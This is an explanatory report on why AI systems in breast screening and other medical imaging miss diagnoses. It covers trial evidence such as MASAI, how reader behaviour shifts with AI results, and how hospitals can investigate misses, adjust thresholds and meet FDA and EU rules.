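| Specificity | 67% (255 of 379) | 86% (326 of 379) | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had recalled before and detected 16 that they had previously missed. Neither the second reader nor the discussion prevented the new misses, since everyone involved had seen the same AI result. But the radiologists also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Both changes moved them towards the program's balance of sensitivity and specificity, as if they had raised their own thresholds. They mostly changed their minds about mammograms that they had considered only mildly suspicious. One reader reversed 97 of 201 positive verdicts in this category but no more than five in the two more suspicious categories. An AI threshold that is too high can therefore cause misses by both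 the system and the readers who see its results.

Independent readers are most valuable if they miss different cancers from the AI. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that they do. The 15 cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the 11 that human readers missed. But the study counted a cancer as missed by the AI only if at least one human reader had flagged it, so the comparison excluded cancers that both the AI and all the human readers missed.

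### The MASAI trial

Reader experiments use sets of mammograms with many cancers and AI errors, whereas a screening trial can show what happens to women in routine screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

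In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The investigators then counted interval cancers between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines their rates with the counts in Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

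| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main purpose was to check that AI support did not cause more cancers to be missed. The investigators decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support was within the accepted margin. The difference was only 11 cancers and could easily be due to chance, although news reports emphasised the 12% reduction.

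AI support also found 76 more cancers at screening. With only 11 fewer interval cancers, most of those 76 would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them one screening round earlier may well have helped the women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. The sensitivity figures are also less comparable than they look, because double reading presumably left some similar cancers undiscovered, and the 73.8% does not count them as missed.

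These good results are compatible with the reader experiments. In Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave 87% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10. Suppose 10,000 women are screened, 60 of them have such cancers, and about a tenth of the 10,000 receive that score. Two radiologists then read 1,000 mammograms containing 52 of the cancers, and one radiologist reads the other 9,000, which contain eight. Readings fall 45%, from 20,000 to 11,000, close to the 44% that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports. Even if the single reader misses a few more of the eight, better detection among the 52 can outweigh the loss.

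The women with those eight cancers are still worse off than under double reading, because they have one reader instead of two and that reader knows the AI score is not high. The reader is also looking at a group of mammograms with fewer than one cancer per 1,000. Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people miss more targets when targets are rarer.

The trial had further limits, according to the Straits Times article *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. It used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. The scanner differences in Switzerland and Aberdeen are a good reason to take the reliance on one type of machine seriously.

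### Replacing one of two readers

Kelly and colleagues used their collection of older British mammograms to simulate replacing the second reader with AI. Reading time fell by 32%, and the number of cancers detected rose by 17.7%. The first reader had worked without AI, so a human had still independently read every mammogram in which the AI missed a cancer. A simulation cannot show whether first readers would become more or less careful if they knew that the second reader was an AI.

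The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial tested AI both as a replacement for one of two radiologists and as a third reader alongside them. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, replacing one radiologist with AI left cancer detection about the same but sent 38% more cases to arbitration. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists did not see the AI result, and that a high enough AI score led to a discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged the mammogram. Because a third reader can only add suspicious cases, both radiologists can still catch a cancer that the AI misses.

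### What an interval cancer reveals about the cause

None of these studies isolates the cause of a missed cancer. MASAI changed the number of readers and the information they saw at the same time, and it did not compare different thresholds or training sets. In the AI group, a single reader could have missed an interval cancer that the AI scored low, or two radiologists could have dismissed one that it scored 10. The cancer might also have been invisible or not yet present at screening.

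The last explanation is common. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, report how two radiologists classified the 429 Swedish interval cancers mentioned earlier. The radiologists saw no sign of cancer on 61% of the women's previous mammograms, found subtle signs on 26% and classified 13% as clear errors by the original readers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, found no abnormality in 82 of 119 Swiss cases (69%).

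If the Swedish proportions applied to the 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group, only about 32 would have shown any visible sign on the mammogram. A lower threshold or more training examples would probably not help detect most of the other 50. They might help with a few, because Transpara gave its highest score to 47 of the 260 mammograms on which Lång and colleagues saw nothing, and about 26 would be expected if the score were unrelated to these cancers. The trial's investigators could shed more light on the causes by publishing each interval cancer's AI score and whether any radiologist had flagged it.

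### Sending selected cases to a person

A hospital without enough staff to check every negative result can check some of them, and the simplest method is to pick scores just below the threshold. In the worked example from the section on theory, the system flags scores of 1 or more. Suppose a specialist also reviews every patient who scores between 0 and 1. This group includes 86% of the missed patients with the common disease, but only 68% of the missed patients with the rare subtype in Case A. It also includes 34% of all healthy patients, which adds a lot of work for the specialist.

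Reviewing this band selects the same additional patients as lowering the threshold to 0, but a human reviewer can clear false alarms before anyone calls the patient back. Review therefore works well when the threshold is slightly too high, but it does not help patients with very low scores, who make up 2% of those with the common disease and 16% of those with the rare subtype.

Developers can also look for uncertainty by training several copies of a model on different samples of patients and referring cases for human review when the copies disagree. This can identify cases for which there was too little training data to give a stable answer. But if all the copies were trained on the same wrong labels, they will give the same wrong answer. A model's stated confidence can be just as misleading. The chatbots reported high confidence in every psychiatric emergency they missed.

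Another option is to give some patients a different test instead of reviewing the same image again. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI identified women whose mammograms had been negative but whose risk of breast cancer seemed high. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that those who then had an MRI had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". MRI can show cancers that are not visible on a mammogram, so this approach might find some of the interval cancers that no reader could have seen, but only in women whom the AI rates as high risk.

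### Detecting unfamiliar cases

A model can confidently give a low score to a disease that was absent from its training data. Anomaly detection tries to find such cases by measuring how unusual an image is, whatever its score. A simple version has four steps:

1. Run many images with common diagnoses through a neural network, and keep the list of numbers that represents each one.
2. Calculate the average and standard deviation of each number in the list.
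3. For a new image, work out how many standard deviations each number lies from its average, square the results and add them up.
4. Send the image to a specialist if the total exceeds a limit. A developer might set the limit so that 5% of ordinary images exceed it.

No step requires an example of the rare disease, so the method is attractive for pathology, where a laboratory may have thousands of slides with common findings and only one or two of a particular rare tumour.

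In an invented example, a network represents each slide by two unrelated, normally distributed numbers, which puts the limit at 5.99. A rare tumour shifts one number by three standard deviations, so 77% of slides with this tumour exceed the limit. If two in 1,000 patients have it, the specialist reviews about 50 ordinary slides per 1,000 patients and sees, on average, 1.5 of the two tumours.

Real networks use far longer lists. If the list has 100 numbers and the tumour still shifts only one of them, normal variation in the other 99 largely hides the change. With the limit adjusted to 124.3, so that 5% of ordinary slides still exceed it, the method detects only 16% of the tumours. Developers therefore have to choose which numbers to include without knowing which ones an unknown disease will affect.

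The method works least well on cases where the network itself is weak. If a tumour shifts one of the two numbers by only half a standard deviation, 7% of its slides exceed the limit, barely more than the 5% of ordinary slides that do. This can happen when the network has never learned to distinguish the tumour from healthy tissue, which is also why the diagnostic model would miss it. Using a separate network for the detector, as Bissoto and colleagues did when searching for subgroups, reduces the risk that the detector and the diagnostic model fail on the same cases.

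Unusual images are often harmless, too. Folded tissue or pen marks can push an image over the limit, and after a change of scanner nearly every slide might go to the specialist. The extra referrals would be a nuisance, but they would also alert the laboratory to the change before it missed many abnormal cases.

### Is a human in the loop a sufficient safeguard?

Good evidence shows that clinicians often do better with AI than alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 reader studies and found that AI assistance raised sensitivity from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. Half of the 34 studies in the full review raised concerns about bias, and on average about half of the images showed cancer. In an eye-tracking study described by RSNA, 12 radiologists judged 150 mammograms more accurately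 with AI, without a clear change in sensitivity or specificity. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* mentions a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

People also catch some of a system's errors. Dermatologists found 12 skin cancers among patients whom DERM had marked for discharge.

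Such averages can hide a loss among the cases that the AI misses. Suppose that an AI system finds 85 of 100 cancers, and that its marks raise a reader's detection of these from 75% to 90%. On the 15 it misses, the reader's detection falls from 71% to 39%, as in the English study. The reader now finds 82 of the 100 cancers instead of 74, but only six of the 15 that the AI missed instead of 11. A hospital that relies on the reader as a safeguard needs to know how many of the AI's misses the reader catches.

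Human review can also fail in the opposite way, when a clinician rejects or overlooks correct advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. With only six cases, it is limited evidence about clinical practice, but it shows that adding a person to an accurate system does not guarantee a more accurate result.

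### Loss of skill

A clinician who regularly works with AI may also become a weaker safeguard over time. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

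The fall is large enough to matter, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, but it may reflect differences between patients rather than a loss of skill among the endoscopists. If doctors tended to use the new AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The effect remained after adjusting for recorded differences, but the records might not show how doctors chose which patients to examine with AI. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill would last.

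Endoscopists find more adenomas with AI switched on. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients may therefore be better off while the AI works, even if the Polish result reflects a real loss of skill. The loss would matter most when the system is unavailable or misses a lesion, because the patient then depends on what the endoscopist can find without help.

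## What clinicians and hospitals should do after a miss

When a patient turns out to have a condition that an AI system missed, staff have to treat the patient quickly and keep the evidence that could explain the miss. A sensible order is to treat the patient first, then save the evidence that would disappear soonest, and look for the cause last. This order follows from the studies described so far, not from a trial of response procedures.

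### The patient and the record

A doctor should recheck the diagnosis, start treatment, and tell the patient and the referring clinician that the earlier result was wrong. If the patient looks ill, a second negative result from the software is not a reason to wait.

Whoever corrects the report should date the correction and leave the original text in place, because investigators will need to know what the first reader wrote. The hospital should also correct any dataset it shares with the manufacturer. Otherwise the patient stays in the data as a healthy example, and a model retrained on that data may learn to repeat the miss.

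### What to save on the same day

Staff should save:

- the original images, and the images as the model received them after any shrinking or conversion
- the score and the threshold in force at the time
- the version of the AI software and the version of the scanner's own software
- the time at which the result appeared, and who opened it

If the workstation doesn't display the score, as in Poitiers, the hospital has to ask the manufacturer for it. The hospital also needs the scanner's version, because an update can shift the scores, as in Aberdeen. For a sepsis model, staff need the whole series of scores and a note of any muted alerts. For a chatbot, they need the full conversation and the exact model version, which its maker may withdraw within months.

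Staff can use these files to run the same images through the same version of the system again. If the score is the same, the images, the model or the threshold probably caused the miss. If the score differs, something may have gone wrong in the original run, such as an incomplete transfer of the scan, which a new threshold or new training data would not correct.

These steps are easier if the hospital has prepared for them. Thomas and colleagues recommend that the manufacturer and the hospital agree before launch how they will share data, including tissue reports, and investigate missed cases. They also recommend a register of misses, with agreed limits beyond which a cluster of similar cases triggers a deeper investigation.

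### Reporting before the cause is known

The hospital should report the miss internally and to the manufacturer without waiting for an explanation. The manufacturer may already have similar reports from other hospitals. In the United States, federal device-reporting rules give hospitals ten working days to notify both the FDA and the manufacturer of a death to which a device may have contributed. Hospitals must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. The rules cover cases in which user error played a part, so a hospital can't leave out a case just because a doctor also overlooked the lesion.

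TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) cites data from the Office of Inspector General, a government watchdog, showing that about half of patient safety events and harms go unreported. ECRI blames complicated reporting systems and workplaces where staff do not feel safe to speak up. A short form that fills in the score, threshold and versions automatically would make reporting simpler and give the regulator the details that incident reports often lack.

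### Scope and image quality

Two quick checks come next because a single case can sometimes settle them. The first is whether the patient and the condition fall within the product's approved use. The skin cancer system DERM, for example, excludes lesions wider than 15 mm, open ulcers and lesions that a doctor has already biopsied. The second is whether the image was good enough. Auditors doing routine checks of the DERM service found that staff had taken a few photographs with an unapproved lens.

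If a disease develops slowly, the reviewers should also ask whether it was present when the system assessed the patient. When a patient returns with cancer in a lesion that DERM has already assessed, the company's panel considers whether the lesion was probably malignant at the first visit or became malignant later. If it became malignant later, DERM did not miss a cancer at the first visit.

### Finding other patients with the same problem

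Other patients may have the same undetected disease, so the hospital should start looking for them before anyone has proved a cause. A reasonable starting group is everyone the system did not flag on the same machine, with the same software versions, since the last check that showed normal performance. Patients whose images no person has read should come first, followed by those for whom a delay would do most harm. The readers should not see the AI result. Thomas and colleagues also advise actively searching for patients who have come back with the same complaint, perhaps through another department.

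The Birmingham figures show roughly how much work this takes. Under DERM's first version, second readers did about 127 reviews and made 46 referrals for each cancer they caught. Under the second version, they did 1,486 reviews and made 588 referrals but found no cancers. A hospital searching its old cases should therefore separate them by software version and start with the version that missed the patient.

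### Testing the cause

Finally, the hospital needs a fair sample of cases to compare. It should include patients whose disease the system caught, patients whose disease it missed, and healthy patients, all from the same machine and period. A second sample from another machine, or from before a suspected change, shows what normal performance looks like. Experts should read the images in mixed order without knowing the outcomes. "The medical algorithmic audit" describes a fuller procedure for this step.

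A hospital that cannot see the system's scores can still compare its current flags with earlier ones. If the system catches fewer sick patients and raises fewer false alarms than before, its scores have probably dropped or the mix of patients has changed. If it catches fewer sick patients but raises just as many false alarms, it is probably worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The manufacturer can confirm either explanation by supplying the scores.

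| Finding | Confirming evidence | Interim safeguard | Lasting remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shifted but still separating | Sick and healthy scores have moved together; a new threshold restores sensitivity at the old false alarm rate | Human reading of every case from the affected machine | A threshold or score correction for that machine | More flags than now; a new check after each update |
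| Scores not separating | Missed patients score much like healthy ones | Human reading of the affected kind of case without the AI result | Retraining, better labels or better images | Months of work by the manufacturer; possible loss of cases the old model caught |
| Label or scope problem | Independent experts reject the label, or the approved use excludes the case | A separate route for excluded patients | Corrected labels, or entry checks that staff can apply | Expert time; fewer patients for whom the AI can be used |
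| Lesion not visible | Experts find nothing when they read the image among others without knowing the outcome | Another test if symptoms persist | A further view, CT or MRI for defined patients | Extra tests, some with radiation, and more false alarms |
| Alert ignored | The log shows a flag before the decision | A named person follows up unanswered alerts | Fewer false alarms, a clearer display or a different reading order | Staff time; possible delays |

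The last row describes a case the system did not miss, though it looks the same to the patient. A hospital that doesn't check the log may spend months asking for a better model. More than one row can apply to the same miss. For the second row, the hospital should ask the manufacturer why the scores overlap before it accepts retraining as the fix. If the product gives probabilities and the hospital has enough cases, closed testing can help it decide how large an update to make.

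### An example from an invented hospital

A hospital uses an AI system that scores hip X-rays from 0 to 100 and flags those that score 50 or more. At night, the on-call radiologist reads only flagged X-rays, and emergency doctors decide about the rest. In the morning, another radiologist reads all of them. One morning, this radiologist finds a fracture on an X-ray that scored 41, and the patient, a 78-year-old woman, has already gone home.

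The hospital calls the patient back for surgery, saves the files and reports the event. Her image is clear, and hip fractures are within the product's approved use. The image was taken in Room 2, where the X-ray machine received a software update four months ago. Since then, the hospital has taken 800 hip X-rays in each of its two rooms. According to radiology reports, later scans and surgical records, 80 from each room showed a fracture.

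| | Fractures flagged at 50 | False alarms at 50 | Fractures flagged at 35 | False alarms at 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 72 of 80 | 72 of 720 | 78 of 80 | 180 of 720 |
| Room 2 | 56 of 80 | 22 of 720 | 70 of 80 | 72 of 720 |

At a threshold of 50, the system catches fewer fractures in Room 2 than in Room 1 and raises fewer false alarms. At 35, its results in Room 2 almost match those in Room 1 at 50. The scores are lower in Room 2 but still separate broken hips from healthy ones, so the first row of the decision table applies.

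Lowering the threshold to 35 in Room 2 would have flagged 14 more fractures and 50 more healthy hips over the four months. The radiologist on call would have had about four more X-rays to read each week, 64 in all, and between three and four false alarms for each additional fracture. Lowering it in Room 1 as well would have added 114 readings and found only six more fractures, with 18 false alarms for each. The hospital should change the threshold only in Room 2, if the product allows it. Until then, the radiologist on call can read every hip X-ray from that room.

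Other patients besides the woman may have been affected. The system left 722 X-rays from Room 2 unflagged, and the morning radiologists found fractures in 24 of them. The radiologists may have missed others, especially if they had seen the AI result. Rereading the remaining 698 at one minute each would take just under 12 hours. If the hospital can't do that all at once, it can begin with the 50 that scored between 35 and 49.

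The hospital should test the new threshold on new X-rays, because it chose the threshold using the same X-rays that it used to measure the benefit. The measured gap in sensitivity was 20 percentage points, but with 80 fractures in each room, the true gap could be anywhere from about 8 to 32. Next month's X-rays will include about 180 healthy hips from Room 2, enough for a rough check of the false alarm rate, but only about 20 fractures, too few to check sensitivity. The hospital should check sensitivity again after another four months, or sooner if someone updates the machine.

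The remedy would have been different if the system had caught the same 56 fractures in Room 2 but raised 72 false alarms, as many as in Room 1. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that catches 72 fractures would produce about 216 false alarms, or nine more for each additional fracture. The hospital might accept that for a while, but it would have good reason to ask the manufacturer for a better model or to look for a fault in the images.

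### Why one memorable miss should not move the threshold

A system that catches 90% of fractures will miss about two of the 20 that patients bring to Room 1 in a month, even when it works as intended, so a miss is no sign that the threshold is wrong. After the woman's return, somebody at the hospital would probably suggest lowering the threshold to 40, since that would have caught her fracture. To usefully estimate how many more fractures a lower threshold would catch, and how many more false alarms it would raise, the hospital would need the scores of many other patients, most of them healthy.

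Reacting to each miss also pushes the threshold down, because staff are more likely to remember a patient who went home with a broken hip than a false alarm that a radiologist dismissed in two minutes. If the hospital kept lowering Room 1's threshold until the system caught 99% of fractures, the system would flag about 295 of the room's 720 healthy hips instead of 72, again assuming the scores follow bell curves. By then, doctors might have stopped taking the alerts seriously and could miss fractures that the system had flagged.

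One miss is still enough reason to act quickly and have a person read similar cases for a few weeks, because this is easy to reverse and a small burden compared with another missed fracture. One miss may also be enough to prove a technical fault, such as results that never reach the archive. It may lead clinicians to reconsider how many false alarms they would accept for each additional fracture detected, but they should choose the threshold based on all the hospital's cases.

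### What professional bodies and regulators ask

Professional guidance covers much of this procedure, but it is usually voluntary. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI advised hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a product, monitor it in use and report AI-related safety events confidentially. The American College of Radiology expects departments in its ARCH-AI recognition programme to review algorithms before adopting them, keep an inventory of them and track their performance. TechTarget reports that ECRI wants clinicians to be trained in each system's proper use and limitations.

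Acceptance testing means checking a product on local patients before relying on it. Thomas and colleagues suggest keeping a human second reader until a system has met its sensitivity target for at least six months at two or more sites. This is a useful minimum, but results from two other hospitals do not show that the threshold suits a third hospital's machines. A hospital should also repeat acceptance testing after any update to the AI or the scanner.

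In the United States, a manufacturer can get advance permission for some later changes by including a predetermined change control plan in its marketing application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024) and the current version in August 2025. The guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects.

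Such a plan might, for example, let the manufacturer set a separate threshold for each make of scanner, within stated limits and after a test on a minimum number of cases. It might also allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that neither sensitivity nor specificity falls on a fixed test set. After a miss, a hospital should ask whether the product has an authorised plan and whether that plan covers the proposed remedy. If not, the manufacturer may need to submit a new application, and the interim safeguard will have to stay in place longer. The plan does not entitle hospitals to alter the product themselves.

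In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The earlier date was 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it by a year. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the Omnibus removed AI in machinery from the high-risk rules but not AI in medical devices. Systems already on the market have a grace period (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), so a hospital should not assume that every older product will meet the new rules in August 2028.

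The Act as adopted in 2024 will require hospitals that use high-risk systems to monitor them, assign trained people to oversee them and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may be discovered two or three years later.

European medical device law already applies, and its relationship with the AI Act may change again. In December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee adopted a position on the subject by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report from Calea Europeană. The committee wants to remove overlapping requirements between the two laws and let manufacturers make certain updates without repeating the full approval procedure. It also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation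 and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-December, before negotiations with member states.

### How many hospitals test their models

In its annual survey, the American Hospital Association asks hospitals about predictive AI in their electronic health records, such as models for sepsis. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reports that 71% of hospitals used such AI in 2024. The table shows what these hospitals did to check it.

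| | At least a few models | All or most models | Hospitals answering "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Tested for bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Healthcare Dive reports that in another analysis, of 2023 data, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. ONC's figures for the same year were higher, at 80% and 73%. The researchers probably counted differently, because ONC's figures for hospitals that had tested all or most of their models were 63% and 44%. If so, the two analyses largely agree, and testing became more thorough in 2024.

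The survey provides little evidence about whether a hospital would detect a missed subtype. A hospital can answer "yes" after comparing a few dozen cases or after a year-long study. One person answered for each hospital, usually the chief information officer, and only about half of the hospitals responded in 2024. The questions cover health record models, not imaging products.

The hospitals that may most need outside help are the least likely to test AI systems locally. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger groups were more likely to do so. Paige Nong, who led the 2023 analysis, told the University of Minnesota that poorer hospitals tend to buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. These hospitals may find it more realistic to pool cases with a larger neighbour than to build their own test teams.

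Responsibility can also be unclear. In 2024, 74% of hospitals told ONC that several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. That may help before a purchase, when doctors, managers and technicians can all contribute. After a miss, one named person should be responsible for saving the score and contacting the other patients.

### What mock jurors thought of a missed bleed

A hospital may worry that a patient will sue after a miss. In *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, 2026), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues studied how the reading order affects blame. They asked 282 people to act as jurors in an invented case. An AI system had correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can worsen bleeding, and suffered permanent brain damage.

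The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment that randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions of a case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the result and then again with it. About 75% of participants found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care after a single reading, compared with about 53% after two. Penn State describes participants as almost 50% more likely to find a breach after a single reading, though the rounded figures give about 40%. If the two groups were of similar size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

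In the experiment, the AI was right and the radiologist rejected its warning, so the results do not show how jurors would judge a radiologist after an AI miss. When the AI misses a bleed, its result supports the radiologist's mistake, and jurors might see the second reading differently. They might be harsher if the record showed that the radiologist had first found the bleed and then withdrawn the finding because the AI disagreed. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality. The participants also judged only the radiologist, not the hospital or the manufacturer, and an invented case cannot predict the result of a real trial.

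Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which both the AI and the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Half of the participants sided with the patient, but the share fell to a third when participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. This suggests that hearing error rates can make jurors more lenient, but the figure needs careful explanation. In Poitiers, the false omission rate was only 2%, although the system missed 11% of the patients with a bleed. A juror who heard only the 2% figure could easily think that the system hardly ever missed a bleed.

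Reading every scan twice also takes longer. Bernstein told AJMC that radiology practices will probably have to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk when a radiologist misses something.
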